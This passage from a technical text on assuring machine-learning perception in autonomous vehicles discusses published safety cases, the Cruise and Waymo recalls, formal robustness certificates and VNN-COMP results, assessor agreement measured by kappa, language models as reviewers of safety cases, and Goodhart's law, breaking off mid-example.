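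A large fleet at least encounters rare surprises sooner. At two million miles a week, something that happens once in 100 million miles occurs about once a year. Waymo encountered one such problem in the spring of 2026, when its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen even after the cars detected a lane that might be impassable, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. Waymo restricted its service in bad weather and had an interim update in every affected car by 20 April, four days before it began a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)).

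### What developers have made public

Several companies say their safety cases are in line with UL 4600, but outsiders can seldom read them. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, has gone further than most by paying for an outside review. Edge Case, the engineering firm that helped UL develop the standard, spent three months on the review in 2026. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

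This is better evidence than Aurora's word alone, because the reviewers had access to the company's systems and staff. But the announcement doesn't give the number of claims they sampled, the problems they found or the failure rates they considered acceptable. Aurora's chief executive also sits on Edge Case's board. The firm deserves credit for disclosing this, and it says that he has no part in selecting projects or reviewing reports, but a reader still can't check the reviewers' conclusion.

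Einride, a Swedish company with cabless electric trucks, published a safety self-assessment in March 2026. In its announcement, Einride (2026) says third parties have audited its safety case but does not name them. In September 2026, Kodiak, another truck developer, described its safety case for long-haul driving as 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure may help in planning a launch, but the remaining 7% could contain the claims that are hardest to support.

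Waymo published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* in 2020, the year UL 4600 first appeared. The paper describes UL 4600 as a suggested standard that lets companies choose their own design process.

| Company | What outsiders can read | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The reviewer's name, the broad method and the overall conclusion | The sampled claims and the evidence for them |
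| Einride | A self-assessment of its safety approach | The auditors' identity and findings |
| Kodiak | A percentage and a launch target | What the percentage counts and what is missing |
| Waymo | An account of its methods; recall reports with causes and dates | How often its cars meet each hazard and respond wrongly |

Recall reports are less flattering than company announcements and often more informative, because US law requires a company to describe the defect and how it was discovered.

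### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, since a stationary car can cause another crash, but it is the wrong response when someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash.

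Road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, but a hazard analysis could have done so. The exact sequence was unusual, but it is easy to foresee that a person might be lying close to a car after a crash. More than six months earlier, the third edition of UL 4600 had introduced its requirements on behaviour after an incident. A prompt to consider the topic gives a team a reason to ask where the injured person might be, even though it doesn't specify what the car should do.

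Field data exposed the fault in a single event that caused severe injuries. A useful indicator would have compared the software's classification of every collision, including minor ones, with a human reviewer's. Minor collisions are far more common, so frequent disagreements might have cast doubt on the classification before anyone was hurt. Counting dragged pedestrians would have given no warning, because the first breach would have been the accident itself. Any such feedback loop also depends on honest reporting, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

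### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. The chronology comes mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | New software release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
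| 22 September | First known event, recorded by Waymo's field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find a cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin, Texas, passes a bus that is loading children |
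| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The change was dangerous only in combination with the older feature, and a perfect detector of stop arms would not have helped. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but none of those miles were driven with the August release.

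Waymo's monitoring worked quickly by most standards. The company decided on a fix 38 days after the first known event and had it in every car 18 days later, which was easier because it owns them all. The behaviour caused no collisions.

However, the diagnosis was incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before 15 November, but the Austin school district had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Some of the others may have had a different cause. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that happened before August can't have come from that month's release.

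At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly on 12 January and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, counts this as the 24th violation in Austin. An indicator that counted only cars moving off to avoid blocking a bus would have missed this incident and shown that the fix worked, whereas one tied to the claim "the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm" would have registered it.

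Waymo had also tested its software with the district's buses in December. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, far more than a staged test is likely to provide. The company says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, so the fleet could collect that evidence quickly if the monitoring recorded every violation.

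Waymo told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said that the cars also performed better than people around school buses, and mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Human drivers do badly, and five of them passed the same bus on 12 January. But the crash figure could be correct even if the cars passed school buses too often, and comparing violations requires knowing how many buses each group encountered. Under UL 4600, Waymo could claim either that its cars always stay stopped or that they pass buses less often than people do. One violation was enough to disprove the first claim, and Waymo hasn't published the rate it would need to support the second.

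Most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them.

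### What a monitoring level would have added

An assessor using a maturity scale would probably have given Waymo a high level for monitoring in the autumn of 2025. The company found an event that had not led to a citation, noticed that similar events were increasing, traced a cause and had committees to act on it. This work was useful, and a company without it might have taken months longer. But the level would have described only Waymo's ability to notice and respond, and its cars kept passing school buses after the response.

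A more demanding maturity level could have helped if it had required indicators tied to claims and an agreed action for each breach. In November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and the district says Waymo refused. Under such a rule, the company would have decided before the first violation how many violations it would tolerate before suspending service at those hours. An assessor could also have asked whether the monitoring covered the remote assistants' answers as well as the software.

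An approver at Cruise who saw a low maturity level might have realized that nobody was checking how the cars classified minor collisions. But a high level based on the number of indicators and the speed of the company's dashboards would have given little protection, because there might still have been no indicator for a person under the car.

Before the stop-sign detector's monitoring checks start running, the safety manager should ask which claim each check could disprove, and who will take the cars off the road if it does.

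## Formal robustness certificates as evidence

However many frames the fleet records, the team has checked the detector only on those frames. A robustness certificate covers a whole region of inputs at once. It is a proof that a model's output stays the same for all input changes within a stated bound. For a model h, an input x and a bound ε, it establishes that

h(x + δ) = h(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

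Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers usually measure with the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so a bound of 2/255 lets every value change by up to two grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a tiny change to all of them.

The formula does not require h(x) to be correct, so a detector that never reported a stop sign would receive a certificate for every image and every bound. The definition in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) therefore starts from an input that the network classifies correctly. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

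### Verifying the network itself

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate limits on the network's output while its input varies within the bound. Take a tiny network with one input x, anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and reports a stop sign if this score is above zero:

score = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately gets a lowest possible score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so it can't prove that the network always reports the sign. But the two neurons are never positive together. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one neuron is 0 in each half, the lowest score is 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

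The calculation without splitting is conservative, so any proof it finds is valid, but it may find none even when the network is robust. An exact method keeps splitting until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a permitted change that alters the output. Each undecided neuron may double the number of cases, so tools often reach their time limit without an answer. A proof from either method gives a deterministic guarantee, with no exceptions within the bound, provided the software is correct.

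### Randomized smoothing

The other main way treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run a base classifier f on each noisy copy, and take the most frequent answer. This vote is a new classifier, g. They prove that g's answer can't change as long as the L2 norm of the change is below

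R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the certified radius.
- σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each value.
- p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the most likely answer for a noisy copy.
- p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other single answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

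For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each can change by up to 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017, or about 0.42 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If the whole change falls on a single value, it can change by up to 163 grey levels.

The proof works because changing the image by δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that even the worst possible f still gives the original answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the original answer keeps at least 75% of the votes after a change of size 0.3, and can lose its majority only when the change reaches 0.64. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because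 some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer just beyond R.

Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network and the team has to estimate it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", the 95% lower limit on p_A is about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to about 0.60. Large radii quickly become impractical to certify. A radius of 3 at the same noise level and confidence would require about three billion noisy copies, all classified as "stop sign".

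The certificate also applies only to g, not to f. Evaluating g with 1,000 copies per frame at 30 frames a second would require the car to run the network 30,000 times a second. If the engineers install f on its own to save time, the certificate doesn't cover the classifier in the car.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Smoothing was once the only certified method for large images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no other that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet photographs and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

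Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on common problems with time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with splitting. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are the best results on five of the benchmarks:

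| Task | Parameters in the network | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
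| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size is a poor guide to the strength of a proof. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image. The shares also aren't typical of ordinary images, because the two small-photograph benchmarks exclude cases that a simple method could prove.

The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the stop-sign detector. Two of the three networks classify over 95% of German signs correctly, yet no tool proved any robustness property for any of the three, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties. This is limited evidence against treating high test accuracy as a sign of robustness, because the 45 properties cover only nine images at five sizes of change, and the networks are an unusual type that stores most weights as +1 or −1.

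Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but it then loses accuracy on unchanged images. In one comparison that Ladner and colleagues report, a network trained for changes of up to 2 grey levels classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8 grey levels, it classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A detector that has to find signs in 95% of frames can lose only a little accuracy before it fails that requirement.

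### Mistakes in the proofs

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that includes counterexamples deliberately made hard to find. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, so an assessor who looked only at process evidence might have expected more errors.

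The organisers rarely know the right answer, so they reject a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not expose faulty tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its 200 proofs may all be valid, but a safety manager should ask for a second tool to check them.

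She should also ask what kind of guarantee "verified" means. One entrant, NNV, has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the developer of SobolBox calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound".

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues found no general way to settle cases extremely close to the boundary. The car's compressed model is a bigger problem than rounding because it needs its own proof.

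### Object detectors, camera movement and weather

Most certificates concern classifiers, which give each image one label and no boxes. VNN-COMP includes a scaled-down YOLO detector, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties. Each property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence. This resembles SR1, but it would allow extra boxes around nonexistent signs, which SR2 limits. The images are 52 by 52 pixels, and a full-size high-definition frame has about 770 times as many values.

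*LipSSD* (2026) surveys other attempts. One calculates the worst-case overlap between the predicted and true boxes for single-object detectors. Another certifies a modified YOLO model that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. A a variant of smoothing certifies both box coordinates and labels within an L2 bound. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification isn't yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. Even a certified overlap would provide little evidence for SR3, since overlap barely limits the error in distance.

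Some work addresses more realistic changes, but only over small ranges or on simple images. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. The movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in half a microsecond. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign, distorts when the viewpoint changes.

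A second network can also generate the changes. In one benchmark, such a generator slants handwritten digits, and several tools proved 64 of 72 properties and refuted the other eight. A team could in principle use a generator that adds fog. The certificate would cover every image in the chosen part of the generator's range, but someone would still have to show that real fog looks like the generated fog.

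### From the proof to MLR2

Suppose the team certifies 1,000 test frames with the radius of 0.64 and wants to use this as evidence for MLR2, the requirement that the detector keep its score in rain, fog, glare and so on. It needs at least six further claims:

| Further claim | Why it might be false |
|---|---|
| The certified output was correct | A certificate can also cover a frame in which the detector missed the sign |
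| The bound covers the real conditions in MLR2 | Rain and glare change the image far more than 0.64 |
| The certified property is enough for the required score | A constant label doesn't fix the position of the box or rule out false signs |
| The certified frames represent those on the road | Each proof covers only the surroundings of one frame |
| The car runs the certified model | Engineers may have compressed it or left out the smoothing vote |
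| The proof itself is sound | The verifier may have a bug, or the sample of noisy copies may mislead |

The second claim fails by a wide margin. If brighter light raises every value in a 224 by 224 image by a tenth of the pixel range, the L2 norm of the change is about 39, roughly 60 times the certified radius. If leaves cover a tenth of a 100 by 100 pixel sign and change the values of the covered pixels by half the range, the norm is about 27.

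The fourth claim is easier to support. If the frames are a fair sample, the certified share of them estimates the share for new frames from the same source. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* shows how robustness proofs can strengthen statistical bounds on the error rate.

The certificate rules out one failure, in which a tiny change to the image, perhaps chosen by an attacker, makes a detected sign disappear. But the certified radius is so small that camera noise of one grey level in every pixel value, which has a norm of about 1.5, falls outside it. Random noise is, however, much less likely than a chosen pattern to change the output.

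In a maturity table, a robustness row might award level 1 for informal trials, level 2 for systematic tests and level 3 for a mathematical proof with independent review. The same certificate would then raise the detector to level 3 without anyone having tested it on images of real rain. Better wording could prevent this. PCMM's top level for validation requires conditions directly relevant to the application, and a robustness row with the same requirement would exclude a bound of 0.64 for a car that has to drive in heavy rain.

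In a safety argument, the certificate supports one claim, and the other six need separate support. A careless author could still link the certificate directly to MLR2, but a reviewer can challenge that link. AMLAS also requires a justification for a formal property, and to write it, the author has to compare an L2 norm of 0.64 with "high" rain. The argument therefore makes the gap between the certificate and MLR2 easier to see than a level alone does.

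### Controllers with a few inputs

The gap is much narrower when a network has only a few inputs with physical meanings. The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, and their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can state a property in ordinary physical units and over a range of flight situations, rather than only near one recorded example. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within about two minutes each. The 47 refutations are also useful evidence because each includes a specific situation in which a network violates the property.

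Some proofs also cover the machine that the network controls. The cersyve benchmark combines the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety limits in one network with two to six inputs. The verifier must show that, within a bounded space, every state approved by a learned safety certificate respects the limits and leads only to approved states. Three tools settled all twelve cases, proving six and refuting six. Such a proof covers the behaviour of the system, which a certificate for the stop-sign detector would not.

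A stability proof for a controller depends on the model of the machine being controlled. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The benchmark models the aircraft's dynamics with a small neural network trained to imitate a two-dimensional quadrotor. Before anyone relies on the proofs in flight, engineers would have to measure how far the real aircraft's behavior departs from that model, for instance in a gust of wind.

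## How far assessors agree

Assessors who disagree about a maturity level or a safety argument have nothing comparable to the valid counterexample that settles the question when two verifiers give conflicting results for a network. Suppose one assessor puts the detector's data at level 2 and another puts it at level 1. They may have read the same file and differ only over whether level 2 requires an external review, a point on which the PCMM report is inconsistent. The grade the safety manager receives therefore depends partly on which assessor she chose.

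Two assessors who give different grades on the same evidence can't both be right, so poor agreement is enough to put a grade in doubt. Good agreement doesn't show that a grade is correct, because assessors can all make the same mistake, as the three specialists who approved MLR1 did.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of ratings on which two assessors match. It is too flattering, because some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

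κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if each assessor assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two assessors grade the same 100 elements. One gives level 2 to 60 of them, level 1 to 20 and level 0 to 20. The other gives 50, 30 and 20. Chance alone would produce 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40% matches. If they match on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

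This version treats all disagreements alike, although a dispute between levels 0 and 2 is more serious than one between levels 1 and 2. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account. In the table, both pairs of assessors use the proportions above, and a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one:

| | Same level | One level apart | Two levels apart | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
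|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second pair | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

By chance, 38 of the 100 ratings would be one level apart and 22 would be two levels apart, giving a weighted total of 38 + 2 × 22 = 82. The first pair's total is 30, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 30/82 ≈ 0.63. The second pair's total is 50, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 50/82 ≈ 0.39.

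These weights again assume equal steps between levels. In *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, El Emam (1998) noted that nobody had yet devised a completely satisfactory weighting scheme for process assessments. A study should therefore publish the full table of ratings so that readers can try other weights.

Kappa can also be low when nearly all the ratings match. If two assessors each grade 97 of 100 items "fully adequate" but pick different items for the other three, they match on 94% of the items. They would match on 94.2% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The assessors may still be competent, but a sample with so little variety isn't enough to tell.

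### The SPICE trials

The software process standard ISO/IEC 15504, also known as SPICE, grades each of an organisation's processes on a capability scale from 0 to 5. The project behind it ran trials in the 1990s, partly to find out whether assessors agreed.

El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, studied a 1996 assessment at an aircraft manufacturer in the UK. For each process, one assessor from inside the company and one from outside attended the same interviews. They took their own notes and chose ratings on a four-point scale, from "not adequate" to "fully adequate", before discussing them. Across 15 processes, kappa ranged from no better than chance to 1. The assessors agreed perfectly on four processes, and nine met the researchers' minimum, a kappa above 0.4. The other six fell short for different reasons:

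| Process | What happened |
|---|---|
| Integrating and testing software | The assessors matched on 94% of ratings, but almost all the ratings were the same |
| Maintenance | The internal assessor, a senior manager, gave much lower ratings |
| Quality assurance | The external assessor gave lower ratings |
| Defining the process | The same external assessor gave lower ratings |
| Implementing the software design | The assessors disagreed in no consistent direction |
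| Peer reviews | The assessors disagreed in no consistent direction |

In quality assurance, the internal assessor defended his higher ratings by saying he knew things the interviewees hadn't mentioned. El Emam and colleagues suspect that he favoured his own organisation, but if his information was right, so were his ratings. Kappa can't distinguish bias from better information. The same doubt applies to PCMM, where the assessor is usually an insider. In the last two rows, neither bias nor a lack of variety explains the result, and the researchers conclude that those ratings depended substantially on who made them.

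Agreement was higher in a later study, *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), in which two assessors used a newer draft of the standard to rate 40 process instances at the French drug company Sanofi. Weighted kappa was between 0.60 and 0.86 for the five attributes they rated, and 0.70 for the resulting capability level. Both assessors came from outside the company and had worked together before, so the improvement may be due as much to the choice of assessors as to the newer draft. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) also found generally high agreement on capability ratings, except on one practice.

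El Emam combined four studies covering 19 projects in seven European organisations. He excluded one case in which an assessor was extremely biased. In the 70 usable cases, the median kappa was 0.62, and a quarter of them had a kappa of about 0.44 or lower. A company can use these figures to judge how well its own assessors agree compared with others, but even a kappa in the top quarter could be too low for approving a car's detector.

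Agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice, because the assessors in these studies shared their evidence. Two teams that chose their own interviewees and documents would have more to disagree about. Disagreement can also go unnoticed when an assessment has only one assessor, as three of 35 did in the first phase of the trials.

SPICE grades software processes, so its agreement figures can't simply be applied to PCMM or technology readiness levels, which use different descriptions. When Alshareef et al. tested their framework for judging maturity models, the developers scored their own models between 83.3% and 93.2%. High scores from a single assessor don't show what a second assessor would have given.

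### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Agreement is harder to measure for safety arguments because reviewers don't rate a fixed list of items. Kappa requires such a list, and nobody can count the places where both reviewers correctly found nothing wrong. Researchers can instead count how many faults both reviewers found.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, reports counts from three published safety cases. Two of its authors read the cases independently and marked every piece of reasoning they considered faulty. The cases concerned flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and a single air traffic system for all European airspace.

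| Safety case | Faults found by A | Faults found by B | Different faults in total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken, which is why its total is 2.

In the vertical separation case, most of the faults B marked were repetitions of one weak inference. B marked every instance, while A marked only the first few. Counting the inference once leaves 15 faults, and it is the only one both reviewers marked. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

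The assessors agreed more on larger questions. Both considered the waste case the most convincing of the three. In the whole-airspace case, both noticed that the author inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of each region without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. The safety case for the stop-sign detector has a similar weakness if it ignores how the car uses the detections.

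The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, B found four of A's ten faults, or 40%. If B's eight faults were also 40% of all the faults, there were 20 in total. The reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed six. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are more likely to find the easy faults.

Greenwell and colleagues wanted a fuller list of faults and didn't design the exercise to measure consistency. It involved only two people, who were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and A had more training in logic. Even so, it is a good reason not to rely on a single reviewer. If two reviewers list different faults, both may be right, and the manager is better off with both lists. But if they give the same element different maturity levels, she has to resolve the disagreement.

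### Language models as reviewers

A second human reviewer is expensive, so researchers have tried language models. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write prompts. They then had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models' reviews sometimes contained made-up information or comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

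Newer models have appeared, so the ranking matters less than the scoring method. A coherent and informative review can still miss the worst fault in the argument. Before using a model, a manager would want to know how many known faults it finds and how many false ones it reports. Agreement between models should carry little weight, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same faults.

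A more modest use, which *CoDefeater* (2024) proposed earlier, is to have a model suggest defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For the detector, a useful suggestion would be that the test frames may show the same signs as the training frames. An engineer can check that in an hour and discard a bad suggestion in a minute, so the model can help even if it is often wrong. If the model suggests no defeaters, however, that is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

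### What improves agreement and what it costs

One remedy is to describe the levels more precisely. "Some testing in bad weather" leaves more room for dispute than "measured results for each of the four fog levels in MLR2". At Sanofi, the assessors added practices wherever they considered the draft standard too vague, including seven for delivering and installing software, such as checking the delivery before installation. Someone has to write and maintain such additions, and if each company writes its own, their grades are no longer comparable.

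A scale with fewer levels can also improve agreement. At the aircraft manufacturer, merging the four ratings into two substantially improved agreement for five processes. At Sanofi, using two or three categories did not substantially improve it. Merging also discards information, so higher agreement does not by itself make a scale more useful.

The data give little support for requiring more evidence, though doing so seems sensible. In *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998) found that the Sanofi assessors agreed slightly less on processes for which they had spent longer gathering evidence. The researchers think that assessors look for more evidence when they feel unsure. This is plausible, and it means the study can't show whether the extra evidence helped.

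An earlier study that El Emam and colleagues cite found that people who had only taken a course gave substantially different ratings from people who had done at least one assessment, but that further assessments made little difference. The internal assessors at the aircraft manufacturer had five days of training, and it didn't prevent the disagreements there. An experienced colleague should therefore rate the same evidence in a new assessor's first case.

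Pairs also need time to settle their differences. For organisation-wide processes, the Sanofi assessors spent about 70 person-minutes per process reaching a joint rating when their agreement was average. According to the fitted model, raising agreement from 60% to 80% would have saved about 25 of those person-minutes. This estimate rests on only ten ratings, and there was no clear effect for processes within a single project. The time spent on discussion is small compared with the harm a wrong approval could do, provided both assessors write down their own grades first. Otherwise the more senior one may decide the result before anyone knows that they disagreed.

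Reviewers of safety arguments can follow a fixed sequence, such as the one Tim Kelly proposed in 2007 and the GSN standard uses: understand the argument, check its notation, check that it states enough for a reader to follow, and only then criticise the reasoning. Yu and colleagues consider this useful because a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to extract the argument from them may comment mainly on the presentation. For the last step, reviewers can use a checklist, such as Greenwell and colleagues' list of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Formal inspections like SMIRK's, with reviewers from several organisations, are demanding because every reviewer has to find time to read the material and then discuss it.

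### A trial on one detector

The SPICE figures and the fault counts come from different systems and measure different things, so they can't show which approach gives the manager a more dependable answer. An experiment on the stop-sign detector could compare the two approaches directly.

The organisers would prepare one file of evidence with no known serious faults and several copies, each with one planted fault. In one copy, the team tested the model only before compression. In another, frames of the same sign appear in both the training and test data. In a third, the detector meets MLR1 but fails SR1, and in a fourth, no requirement limits the processing time. These faults would represent honest mistakes, so the organisers would need a separate trial for evidence written to pass the assessment.

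The organisers would then randomly assign reviewers with similar experience to one of the two approaches. Half would grade the evidence on a maturity scale, and the other half would review a safety argument built on the same evidence. Each reviewer would work alone, choose "approve" or "send back", and list the reasons. The organisers could calculate kappa for the verdicts within each group, count how often reviewers found the planted fault, and record the hours spent. Reviewers using a scale without a row for requirements might agree closely and still miss the last two faults.

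The trial would have to be fairly large. If reviewers using one approach catch a particular fault half the time and those using the other catch it 70% of the time, about 90 reviewers per approach would have to examine that fault for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company could start with a dozen people to check whether the instructions are clear. Language models could review the same files at little extra cost. Both people and models must also review the file without planted faults, because otherwise a reviewer who sends everything back would get a perfect score.

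## Scores and safety cases written to pass

The people who prepare the evidence usually want the approval, and their contract or launch date may depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a central bank uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Maturity scores and safety cases can both become targets, though in different ways.

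### Buying the cheapest points

Suppose each piece of work the team could do next takes c weeks, adds s points to the score and reduces the risk by r. A team that wants a safer detector starts with the work that has the highest r/c, while a team that needs a certain score starts with the highest s/c. The two orders are sure to match only if points are proportional to risk reduction, and nobody knows how much each level reduces the risk.

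The detector's levels are 2 for data, 2 for model testing, 1 for uncertainty and 0 for monitoring. Say the company adds a row for documentation, where the detector is at 1, and approves any component with a total of 8. The team has 6 points and needs two more. The costs below are invented:

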